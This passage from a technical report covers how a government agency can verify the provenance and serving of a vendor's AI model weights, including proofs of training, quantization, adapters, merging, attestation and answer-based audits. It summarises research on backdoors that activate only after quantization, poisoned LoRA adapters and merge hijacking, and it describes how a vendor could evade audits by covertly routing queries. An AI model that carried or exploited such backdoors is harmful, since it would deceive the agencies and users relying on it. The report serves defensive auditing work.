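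All of this would prove only how an adapter was trained. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Mauricio Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Proving a run that used $10 million of computing would then cost about $5 trillion. Attested hardware, by comparison, might make training about 20% slower.

### zkLLMPoT proves a test score

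Instead of proving every training step, a vendor can prove a property of the finished model. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that a model is close to the best fit for its committed data. This could work well for simple models with a single best set of weights, but a large neural network has many good sets.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, offer an approach for language models. The name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training", but the system proves how a set of weights scores on a test:

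1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the model's error at predicting text, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The vendor commits to the weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The vendor runs the committed model on them and proves the score.

Because the vendor commits first, it can't tune the model to the test. The proof covers a single forward pass, so it requires the same amount of computation whether training ran for a thousand steps or a million.

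In a 512-token test, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. Softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of the proving time on the smaller models.

Liang and colleagues got these figures by timing the main operations separately, on made-up numbers in arrays of the right size, and adding up the results. They did not time a complete proof for a trained model. The figures also exclude the commitment to the weights, which took another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. That time grows roughly in proportion to model size, so committing to the agency's 70-billion-parameter model might take two and a half hours on one GPU, though the vendor would have to do this only once.

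The proof does not establish claims 2 or 3. In the replay example, training on the three declared examples gave a weight of 0.6012, and adding a hidden fourth gave 0.6411. Suppose the auditor tests both models on an input of 1, where the correct answer is 0.62, and accepts any squared error below 0.001. Both models pass, and the vendor could honestly prove either score. Liang and colleagues state that their protocol does not cover the backward pass, and they warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from.

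The proof helps with part of claim 1. If the agency knows the commitment to the delivered weights, the vendor can't substitute a better-behaved model for the test. The vendor could still use other weights to answer real queries, so those answers would need their own proofs. A safety score is weak evidence for claim 4 because the test may not include whatever triggers the loyalty.

An agency that holds the weights could run the same test itself at almost no cost. zkLLMPoT would be more useful to an outside evaluator if the vendor won't share the weights. The evaluator might adapt it to Choi and colleagues' memorization test by having the vendor commit to successive checkpoints and prove each one's error on a declared document. That would give some evidence for claim 3, but nobody appears to have tried it.

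### What faster hardware could change

Engineers have designed chips and GPU software that compute parts of a proof hundreds or thousands of times faster than an ordinary processor. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 of these designs and found that only three had been tried on neural networks, all of them image models. None was built specifically around the table lookups that non-linear functions need.

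Speeding up one part of a proof leaves the other parts as slow as before, so the total time falls by less. The Chimera design made one part, sumcheck, about eight times faster, but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Xia and colleagues made four software changes to a system that proves language models' answers, but the total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some changes cancelled out others.

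A proof can fail because it runs out of memory. Proving one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of text needed more memory than a 40 GB card has, but took 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. Even if better hardware made every part of the proof 100 times faster, proving the fine-tuning steps that Xia and colleagues measured would still take 50 to 111 times as long as performing them. Vendors would probably need to prove less of the run in addition to using faster hardware.

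### Proving only a sample

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the vendor commit to its intermediate results throughout training but prove only the steps an auditor selects. The vendor would rerun each selected step on its GPUs and prove that a random sample of the results was correct. The proof would follow the GPU's floating-point rounding, which removes the fixed-point mismatch.

They estimate that this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, mainly because the vendor would have to make its GPUs give repeatable results. That excludes the proofs themselves, and they estimate that proving one step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours.

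Sampling can miss cheating here, as it can in a replay check. If the auditor checked 4,605 random entries from each large calculation, they would almost certainly notice if 1% of the entries were wrong. If only one in a million were wrong, the chance of noticing would be about 0.5%. The auditor would also have to select a step in which the vendor had cheated.

The proposal doesn't eliminate trusted hardware either. A vendor could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never happened, so the auditor would install devices that record the traffic between the vendor's machines. The agency would rely on those devices instead of the chip maker's attestation keys.

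In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a deployable prototype was about 36 months away. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving a complete backward pass in floating-point arithmetic, which nobody has yet done, even for a language model with a million parameters. The first version would exclude reinforcement learning and models that send each token through only some of their weights, although both are common at the frontier. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes re-execution on isolated machines its tentative first choice and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback "if and when they mature".

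## What happens to the link when weights are quantized, merged or given adapters?

Signatures, attestation quotes and replay checks all apply to one exact set of files, identified by its hash, and the agency may never run those files. Its staff might quantize the weights, shrinking them from 140 GB to about 35 GB so the model fits on fewer GPUs. They might also add an adapter (extra weights trained on the agency's procedures) or merge the model with another one. Each change produces a new file with a new hash, so claim 1 (that the weights in use are the weights the vendor delivered) stops being true even if everyone is honest. The agency then needs evidence that the new file was made from the delivered one through a known conversion.

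### Why the hash stops matching

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest methods, in which a program divides the weights into blocks, scales each block by its largest weight and moves every weight to the nearest value on a fixed list. A 4-bit number allows 16 values. If the program uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and the largest weight in a block of four is 0.70, each step is worth 0.10.

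| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored 4-bit value | Weight the model now uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| −0.23 | −2.3 | −2 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0.36 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.40 |

The new file contains 6, −2, 7 and 4, plus the step size. Its hash looks unrelated to the original file's hash. The hash of a different model's quantized file would look just as unrelated, so comparing hashes can't distinguish an honest conversion from a swap.

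Anyone who has the original weights can repeat simple rounding. With the same software version, number format and block size, the agency should get an identical file and a matching hash. Block size matters because a larger block may contain a larger weight, which changes the rounding step for the rest of the block.

Calibrated quantization methods are harder to reproduce because they run the model on sample text and choose the rounding that changes its internal calculations least. An auditor who wants the same file needs the sample text, the code and any random seed used to select the sample. Even then, small numerical differences between GPUs could push a weight across a rounding boundary and change the hash.

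You can't always tell from a file's format which kind of quantization method produced it. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) explains that GGUF, a format Ollama uses, includes plain rounding, methods that optimise the rounding from the weights alone, and methods that use sample text. Volunteers often convert models and upload the results, so the agency could easily download a quantized copy from someone with no connection to the vendor.

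### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Even a perfect conversion can produce a harmful model, because many different sets of original weights round to the same file. The weights 0.62, −0.18, 0.70 and 0.41 would also become 6, −2, 7 and 4. A dishonest vendor can therefore build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once the buyer quantizes it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues were the first to show that a large language model can be altered to behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. Their altered version of StarCoder-3b, a code-writing model, produced secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and 2.8% of the time at 8 bits. The unaltered model scored 70.5%, so a buyer who tested only the full-precision weights would have preferred the altered one. In another test, the quantized model mentioned McDonald's in up to 74.7% of its answers, although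 the full-precision version almost never did. A model that promoted a politician or a company would have a crude form of secret loyalty. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, because the team lacked the computing power to try 70 billion.

The 2025 study extended the attack to nine GGUF types, and a single altered model could target all of them at once. The share of insecure code differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized versions. An agency therefore can't protect itself just by choosing a more complicated quantization method. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) describes the same kind of attack on common 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

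In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) tested two models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model swapped friend and foe. After quantization, one of them inverted 85% of the friend-or-foe terms. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier to train. The altered models also lost 5 to 6 points on a standard translation score at full precision, which a careful buyer might have noticed.

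The attack's effect depended heavily on the exact format. When Dardini and colleagues built the attack for 8-bit weights, one model inverted 84% of the terms in that format, 46% in a 4-bit format called NF4, and only 5% in two other 4-bit formats. A conversion record that lists only "4-bit" would therefore omit a detail that can determine how the model behaves.

Models that use software tools may be vulnerable too. In a small probe in *AGENTQ* (2026), a model made an unwanted tool call in all 20 runs with NF4 weights and in none of 20 runs with 16-bit weights. The runs repeated only two prompts with randomness turned off, so they provide little more evidence than running each prompt once would.

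One defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before rounding them. When Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested this on Phi-2, the share of secure code at 8 bits rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, but ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to write code. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, point out that choosing the right amount takes some knowledge of the attack, which the buyer probably doesn't have.

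Their own method needs only harmless sample text and the full-precision weights. It compares what each part of the model outputs before and after quantization, then stores a correction as extra weights. In tests of three attacks that made a 3-billion-parameter model obey harmful requests, it cut the success rate from 82–88% to below 4%. It also worked against a newer attack that largely defeated the older defences. But none of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and the method assumes the full-precision model is harmless. Both defences also change the model again, so the agency would need a record of the repair as well as the quantization.

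An agency also should not expect quantization to remove an existing backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found that quantizing backdoored models either left the backdoor working or made the models useless on ordinary inputs.

### Adapters can change a model without touching its files

An adapter's extra weights usually come from LoRA. For each matrix of original weights $W$, this method trains two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the model uses

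$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it contains 67 million weights. With a width of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many.

In the toy model, $W$ is 0.58. If $B$ is 0.3 and $A$ is 0.1, their product is 0.03 and the model behaves as though its weight were 0.61, the same weight a vendor got earlier by secretly training on an extra example. The file containing 0.58 still passes its hash check because nobody has altered it. An agency that checks the base model's signature but not the adapter's could therefore run a model that nobody has vouched for.

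This is a realistic risk for anyone who uses public adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and that users often deploy them after only a quick check. It also shows that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor an adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) estimates that about 89% of public adapters lack released training data, although its wording is ambiguous and the figure may include some adapters trained on public datasets.

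In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters that behave normally on a trusted base model but misbehave once that base is quantized. In one test, an adapter was meant to flag unsafe content. With the base at full precision, it passed 7.3% of the targeted unsafe content as safe, the same as a harmless adapter. With the base quantized to NF4, it passed 70.7%, compared with 7.7% for the harmless adapter. The attacker didn't alter the base model or need to know which quantization settings the victim would use, although the attack was less reliable on settings the adapter hadn't been trained for.

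The order of quantizing and attaching the adapter also affected the result. Averaged over five quantization methods, the attack on the content filter succeeded 75% of the time when the team quantized the base and then attached the adapter, and 54% of the time when they added the adapter first and quantized the sum. If $Q$ denotes quantization, $Q(W) + BA$ and $Q(W + BA)$ are different models made from the same files, so an auditor needs to know the order of the steps as well as which files were used.

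*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes screening adapters for unusual patterns in their weights. Li and colleagues' adapters would be hard to find with simple statistics. The one in their content test had an overall size of 14.85, compared with 14.82 for the harmless adapter. Li and colleagues didn't test their adapters against the 2026 paper's detector, which uses more detailed measurements.

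Li and colleagues had more success with a paired audit, which asks the model the same questions before and after quantization and counts how often a correct answer becomes wrong. The audit rejected the malicious adapters at least 99% of the time and a harmless one at most 4% of the time. These attacks affected whole categories of request, so 60 questions for each type of correct answer easily triggered them. A loyalty that responds only to a password would pass the audit unless the auditor happened to include the password.

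### A merged model inherits its parents' gaps

Merging combines several models of the same design into one. The simplest method takes a weighted sum:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \lambda_1 W_1 + \lambda_2 W_2 + \dots + \lambda_n W_n$$

The shares $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_n$ usually add to 1. If one parent's weight is 0.58 with a share of 0.7, and another's is 0.64 with a share of 0.3, the merged weight is 0.598. An auditor who has both parents and their shares can repeat this sum with little compute, but no one can identify the parents from 0.598 alone, because countless other pairs give the same number.

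A merged model is therefore only as well documented as its least documented parent. K2-Horizon's developers merged five specialist copies. If four had complete training records and the fifth had none, an auditor could confirm that the developers merged the copies correctly but couldn't tell what the fifth had been trained on.

A single malicious parent can compromise a merged model. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a malicious model that passed its backdoor to the merged model, which remained useful for its ordinary tasks. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes how components planted in the parents can undermine the merged model's safety training. The merged model therefore needs to be tested even if each parent has been tested separately.

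Merging in a malicious adapter can do the same without any further training. In an experiment from *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model refused 98–99% of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% afterwards.

### Four ways to restore the link

The vendor could sign every variant it publishes. This takes little extra work, because an OMS manifest can cover a quantized folder as easily as the original, but the agency would still be relying on the vendor's word. Sharif's draft would add a quantization record containing the hashes of the original weights, the new file and the conversion tool, and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. But the draft's steps for checking a full chain go from the deployed system to the original weights without mentioning the quantization record, so an agency should add that check itself.

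Alternatively, the agency could convert the signed originals itself. This is probably the best choice for a buyer that holds the full weights and can use simple rounding, because the buyer doesn't have to trust an outside converter and its auditor can repeat the work. It doesn't protect against a model built to misbehave after quantization. Egashira, Vero and colleagues designed their attack to target buyers who do their own conversion, and they recommend testing the quantized model before using it.

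If someone else has to convert the weights, they could do it inside a TEE. PAL\*M, the attestation system that Chantasantitam and colleagues built, has a definition that covers both fine-tuning and quantization:

$$M_{\text{opt}} = \text{Opt}(M, M_{\text{tok}}, T, [M_{\text{adp}}, D_{\text{opt}}])$$

Here $M$ is the input model, $M_{\text{tok}}$ its tokenizer and $T$ the settings. The brackets hold an optional adapter and dataset, $\text{Opt}$ is the method, and $M_{\text{opt}}$ is the resulting model. The processor signs hashes of all these. Quantizing an 8-billion-parameter model with the AWQ method took 774 seconds without these records and 813 seconds with them, which is 5% longer.

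Chantasantitam and colleagues treated that job as having no dataset. But AWQ normally uses sample text to choose its scaling, as Li and colleagues note, so an auditor should require the dataset's hash in the quote. PAL\*M doesn't define an operation for merging several models, though its design lets users add new ones. The hardware attacks that defeat attested training would also work against attested conversions.

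If nobody kept the conversion code or the seed, an auditor might need to fall back on testing whether the converted weights are numerically close to the originals. In the four-weight example, correct rounding never moves a weight by more than half a step, or 0.05, and the largest movement was 0.04. A weight that had moved by 0.20 would need an explanation. Calibrated methods need a looser limit, because some of them shift certain weights to make up for errors in others.

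Closeness doesn't establish that two models behave the same way. Suppose a model multiplies the four weights by the inputs 1, 1, −1 and 1, and approves a request if the total is above zero. With the original weights, the total is

$$0.56 - 0.23 - 0.70 + 0.36 = -0.01$$

so the model refuses. With the rounded weights, the total is 0.10 and it approves, although every weight passed the closeness test. The other set of originals (0.62, −0.18, 0.70 and 0.41) gives 0.15 and also approves. Two models that round to exactly the same file can therefore give opposite answers at full precision, which Dardini and colleagues prove more generally. In a large model, an attacker has billions of these small differences to arrange.

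A closeness test would still catch someone who quantized a different model altogether, but it would miss a dropped setting like the one in the Apertus team's conversion.

### The chain of records for the agency's model

Suppose the agency trains an adapter on its own procedures, adds it to the delivered weights and quantizes the result to 4 bits. A complete chain would contain five records:

| Step | Hashes of the inputs | Hash of the output | How an auditor can check it |
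|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's training | Starting weights, data, code, settings | Delivered weights, 140 GB | Attestation or a partial replay |
| Adapter training | Delivered weights, agency's data, code, settings | Adapter | Attestation or a replay |
| Adding the adapter | Delivered weights, adapter, scaling factor | Combined weights, 140 GB | Repeat the sum |
| Quantization | Combined weights, tool, settings, any sample text | 4-bit weights, about 35 GB | Repeat the conversion or check its attestation |
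| Testing | 4-bit weights, test questions | Test results | Repeat the tests |

The auditor starts with the hash of the 4-bit weights and works backwards, matching each record's inputs to the outputs of an earlier record, until the chain reaches the vendor's declared run. If the agency had merged in another model, the auditor would have to trace that model back to a declared run too.

If a contractor had supplied the adapter without a training record, the chain would break there, even though every hash for the vendor's weights still matched. The promotion gate that Tan and colleagues propose could quarantine the model until the contractor provided the record.

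Adding the adapter and quantizing the result take little compute, so the agency can repeat both steps in full as long as it keeps the original 140 GB of weights and the exact software. The agency should run its safety tests on the 4-bit weights, because it plans to use those and some harmful behaviour may not appear in any earlier version.

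## How does a government know which weights are answering its queries?

Even if the agency has verified the 140 GB weight file on disk, the server answering its queries may be running something else. On its own machines, the agency can have the operating system check each piece of the file as the server reads it, then check the copy in memory later. If the vendor runs the machines, the agency has to rely on attestation or on statistical tests of the answers. Those tests often catch a vendor that saves money by using a different model, but they would probably miss one that sends a few chosen queries to an altered copy of the same model.

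### Checking weights as they load

If the agency hashes the file at 9:00 and the server reads it at 9:05, an attacker has five minutes to replace it. The attacker may not need to touch the file at all. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a commentary on Apple's cloud AI service, mentions an attack called Sleepy Pickle that swaps a model's weights while a program loads them.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in TEEs, closes the gap between checking the file and reading it:

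1. A tool packs the weights into a read-only disk image, splits the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them.
2. The operator puts the root into the operating system's start-up settings, which the processor measures at launch.
3. Whenever the server reads a block, a Linux feature called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root. If they don't match, the read fails.

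The agency's file would have about 34 million blocks, and the tree would add about 1.1 GB. In Tinfoil's tests, loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with these checks, but a server normally loads a model only once, when it starts.

The agency also needs evidence that the operating system doing the checking is the right one. Measured boot provides this, even on servers without a TEE. Each program that runs during start-up hashes the next one before handing over to it, and a security chip updates a running value:

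$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{hash of the next program})$$

Software can add to the value that measured boot records but can't set it to a chosen number, so a single altered program changes the final value. Measured boot records an altered program but doesn't stop it from running, so a separate machine should check the value before sending the server any queries.

dm-verity stops helping once the weights are in GPU memory. An administrator who can log in might overwrite them there or start a second server with a different model. The agency can recheck the copy in memory with the GPU hashing that Gan and Ghodsi developed, preferably at random times. If an intruder swaps the weights for ten minutes and the agency checks once an hour, the chance of catching the swap is one in six. Different staff should control the checking program, since the server's administrators are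 among the people it is meant to catch.

### Attested inference

A vendor that serves the model can run it in a TEE and prove what the server is running before the agency sends a query:

1. The server creates a pair of keys inside the TEE and keeps the private key there.
2. The agency's software sends the server a random number.
3. The server returns an attestation report that covers the random number, its public key, its software and the root hash of the weights.
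4. The agency's software compares the report with the values it expects. If they match, it encrypts the query with the server's public key.

The random number stops the vendor from reusing an old report. The key stops the vendor from attesting one machine and answering from another, because only the attested machine can decrypt the query.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that works much like this. Software on the customer's side checks the evidence from AMD processors, while Intel checks the evidence from its own processors and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. Cohere publishes the server's source code so that customers can rebuild it and compare the measurements. The list of measurements covers the firmware, operating system, inference software and GPU but doesn't mention weights. An agency should ask Cohere whether any of those measurements includes a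 hash of the weights, as Tinfoil's does.

Leaving the weights out of an attestation is a serious gap. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) describes an audit of one service whose attestation measured neither the weights nor the serving software. The operator might also have been able to add an administrator login key, and the attestation didn't show whether anyone had.

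*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested services every day, records a model swap. On 5 May 2026, a customer's software asked for DeepSeek-V3.1 and found, by comparing model names, that the service was offering a Qwen model instead. In one snapshot of the registry, only 1 of 22 entries passed every automated check, although some of the others had timed out or no longer existed.

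Some vendors may want to put their models on the agency's machines without letting the agency read the weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the vendor ships encrypted weights and a key service releases the decryption key only to an attested virtual machine. The agency would control the building and the hardware, but its auditors couldn't examine the model. The agency should at least require the virtual machine to attest the hash of the decrypted weights, and an independent evaluator should hold a readable copy.

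*private ai clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run private AI services of this kind, and says OpenAI and Anthropic are probably building them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, a design study, distinguishes between the model's owner, the data's owner and the company providing the computers. Most of these services, like the TEEs they run on, protect a customer's data from whoever runs the computers, but a government worried about a secret loyalty needs protection from the model's owner.

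### Does Apple's Private Cloud Compute cover the weights?

Apple's Private Cloud Compute answers requests that are too demanding for the AI on an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company uses a transparency log to record measurements of all the code on its servers, and it publishes the software for inspection. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attested software matches a release in the log, so a server running unlisted software can't read the request.

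The guarantees only partly cover the weights. Apple gives model files the same protection against tampering as code, which should stop an intruder from replacing them. But it doesn't list the production weights among the things it publishes. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers can run the server software on their own Macs with "demonstration models". They can check what the software does with a user's data, but these tools don't let them trace the production model to a training run.

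In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) had to test the model from outside. They ran benchmarks from December 2025 to early March 2026, then repeated selected requests to check that the model hadn't changed. The answers stayed the same, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. They also found that the servers accepted user tokens with invalid signatures, although Apple's published source code contains a check for this, so reading the source code is not enough to learn how a server behaves.

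In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of the hardware there and still approves all the software. Apple promises to publish all binaries, but the announcement doesn't mention weights.

In PCC, a relay run by an outside company hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for Apple to send one person's requests to a special server. The same arrangement would be useful to a government, because a vendor serving many customers this way would find it harder to give a disloyal model only to the agency. The protection would be weaker if the content of the queries revealed who was asking.

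### Testing the answers

An agency that holds the reference weights can also check the vendor's answers without special hardware, but not by rerunning a sample of queries and comparing the answers word for word. Harmless differences between machines can change a word, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research that found this problem, along with a study in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights.

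*API-TAIL* (2026) instead measures how surprising each answer is to the reference model. For an answer with $L$ tokens, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$, which is higher when the reference model assigns the token a lower probability. $H_t$ is the expected surprise under that model, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. Suppose an answer has 25 tokens, each with an expected surprise of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 25, with a standard deviation of 5. A total of 28 gives a score of 0.6, which is ordinary. A total of 42 gives 3.4, which suggests that another model wrote the answer.

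Honest vendors use different settings, so the test first adjusts for any shift that affects the whole batch. It then counts the scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest vendor's settings would produce. An audit of 200 answers cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The table shows how often the test caught a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

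| Substitute model | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. At that rate, an agency that ran the test weekly would get three or four false alarms a year. The researchers also calibrated two older tests, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for the same range of honest settings. Neither test then caught any of the 10% substitutions the researchers tried on short answers.

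Other tests identify a service's model by asking it special questions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes one that used eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But a dishonest vendor could recognise the questions and send them to the declared model. The 2025 study therefore recommends queries that look like ordinary traffic.

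A vendor hiding a secret loyalty might divert only 1 query in 10,000 to an altered model. A sample of 200 would include a diverted query about 2% of the time, and one odd answer wouldn't be enough to raise suspicion. The agency could instead score every answer. At API-TAIL's slower rate, scoring a million answers would take one GPU about 28 days for a model with 27 to 31 billion parameters. About 100 of those answers would come from the altered model. If the unaltered model's scores followed a normal distribution, about 1,350 of its answers would also score above 3. The altered model's answers might not stand out at all, since a lightly retrained copy would probably write more like the original than any substitute in the table does.

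The vendor could also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a service could hide the switch by making it late and keeping the claimed model's earlier text in the conversation.

### What fixed weights leave open

In the toy model, a weight of 0.58 turns an input of 2 into 1.16. If the server changes the input to 3 before the model receives it, the output is 1.74, although the weight is correct. A vendor can change a language model's answers in the same way by adding a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's query. Several other parts of a service can change the answers too:

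| Part of the service | How it could change the answers | What the agency should require |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It tells the model to favour one supplier | The full text, and a hash of it in the attestation |
| Routing | Software sends queries on one subject to another model | The hash of the weights behind each answer |
| Retrieved documents | Someone edits a file that the model consults | A saved copy or hash of each document used |
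| Tools | A search tool leaves out certain results | The tool's version and a log of its outputs |
| Serving settings | A shorter context window cuts off part of a long file | Fixed settings, included in the attestation |
| Updates | The vendor installs new weights or software | Time to test the new version before approving it |

Some of these parts change often. *Referential Security* found that a service's configuration kept shifting between many states while its provider considered the model unchanged. PCC also has parts that can change. ConductAtlas's copy of the table of contents for Apple's security guide lists agents that use tools, as well as settings and downloaded files that can change a server's behaviour while it runs.

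Statistical tests don't fill this gap. API-TAIL treats a default system prompt as an honest variation because many honest vendors use one. It therefore isn't designed to flag a prompt that tells the model to favour someone.

The agency and its provider should agree in advance on how to handle updates. The agency's software could refuse any server whose measurements differ from the approved ones, as one client in the private inference registry does until someone reviews the new version. That prevents silent changes, but it could cut off the service or delay an urgent security fix. The contract should therefore let the agency keep using the old version while it tests the new one.

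### The Anthropic ruling

A vendor's power to change its models has already become a legal issue in the United States. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, as a supply-chain risk. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the dispute followed failed negotiations in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In August, a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful.

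Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law, according to Press Rundown. The government had feared hidden "red line" restrictions in the software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission.

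Load-time checks on machines the military controls could test part of that reply, because the server wouldn't load altered weights. The checks couldn't reveal a restriction that a vendor had trained into the model before delivery.

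## What would it take to bind a frontier model, and how near is it?

A vendor could sign and log the records of a frontier training run today, and an auditor with a few hundred GPUs could replay a small part of it. Nobody has publicly attested, exactly replayed or proved a run of that size. The closest attempt is OPEN-1B, a 1.61-billion-parameter model that Donaghy and colleagues made reproducible step by step. Training a trillion-parameter model that used all its weights on each of 15 trillion tokens would take more than 20,000 times as much computation as training OPEN-1B.

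### What changes at frontier scale

A frontier run keeps thousands of GPUs busy for months, and each of its features strains some methods more than others.

| Feature of the run | Methods under most strain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of GPUs | Attested training, exact replay | Every server must attest its share, and the order of additions depends on how the vendor divides the work |
| Restarts | Replay | The record must restore the optimizer, random numbers and place in the data exactly |
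| Changes to code or settings during the run | Attested training, advance commitments | The auditor must review the new code, and earlier commitments no longer describe the run |
| Several stages | Signed records | One missing record breaks the chain |
| Reinforcement learning | Replay, proofs, advance commitments | The model writes its training data as it goes, often using live tools |

Engineering problems interrupted even OPEN-1B's month-long training run on 48 GPUs, splitting it into seven segments, each of which restarted from a saved checkpoint. The team had to repeat some steps, and as a test it compared their hashes with those from the first attempt. Because the order of the data was fixed in advance, the run could also have resumed on a smaller cluster without changing the data that came next, which conventional training software doesn't guarantee.

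Restarts create branches in a training run. If a run fails at step 50,000 and resumes from step 49,000, there are two versions of those last thousand steps. A dishonest vendor could create many such branches on purpose and declare only the one it liked. The training record should therefore include abandoned branches and the reason for each restart.

Interventions are easier to audit when they follow a written rule. OPEN-1B's software skipped five steps whenever the gradient became too large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps, and an auditor can apply the same rule. If an engineer decides by hand to skip some data, the auditor can only judge the engineer's explanation. Developers may also change the code during training. In an earlier run, the team noticed the gradient rising slowly after about 116 billion tokens, traced this to a fault in its code, and fixed it. With attested training,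 thousands of GPUs might sit idle while the auditor reviewed such a fix.

The overhead of exact replay may also grow with the cluster. To fix the order of additions, OPEN-1B's servers exchange their full results in rounds. Four servers need two rounds, and 1,024 would need ten. In tests, the exchange took 1.13 times as long as the standard method with two servers and 3.54 times as long with six, partly because six isn't a power of two.

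### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A vendor can't commit to the attempts and scores before the run, because they don't exist yet. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* leaves this problem open.

The vendor can instead log the data as the model produces it. *VST* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that saves each prompt, the tokens the model chose, their probabilities and an identifier for the system's state. Running the agents again would produce different text, so "replay" here means rebuilding an episode from its log. The log accepts only additions, but *VST* doesn't claim that it would reveal tampering. An agency would want the vendor to commit to each batch of episodes before training on it.

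With such a log, an auditor could recompute each weight update from the recorded tokens and scores, but would find it harder to tell whether the recorded episodes were a fair sample. Suppose the model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B, which helps the principal, 20% of the time. A vendor could run the task many more times than it declared and keep extra Bs. The auditor would notice 100 Bs in a row, but probably not 25 Bs in 100 attempts, because a fair sample would contain 20, give or take 4.

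The vendor could close this gap by deriving the random choices from a committed seed, as OPEN-1B does for its starting weights. The auditor could then regenerate the same answers, if both sides' software gave identical results. OPEN-1B's run included only pretraining, so it didn't test this.

Live tools make replay harder still. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, explains that replaying an action means restoring the files, services and login sessions it used. The system rejects a replay if the restored environment doesn't match its recorded fingerprint, for example because something has changed or a dependency is missing. A developer can discard that episode, but an auditor has to decide whether the mismatch was innocent. If the model read a web page that has since changed, the auditor has to rely on the vendor's saved copy.

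Attested hardware suits this kind of training better than replay does, because it records what the program received at the time. It still can't show that those inputs came from genuine sources. A vendor could run a false website, and the attestation would record the model reading it.

### Storing the run and replaying it

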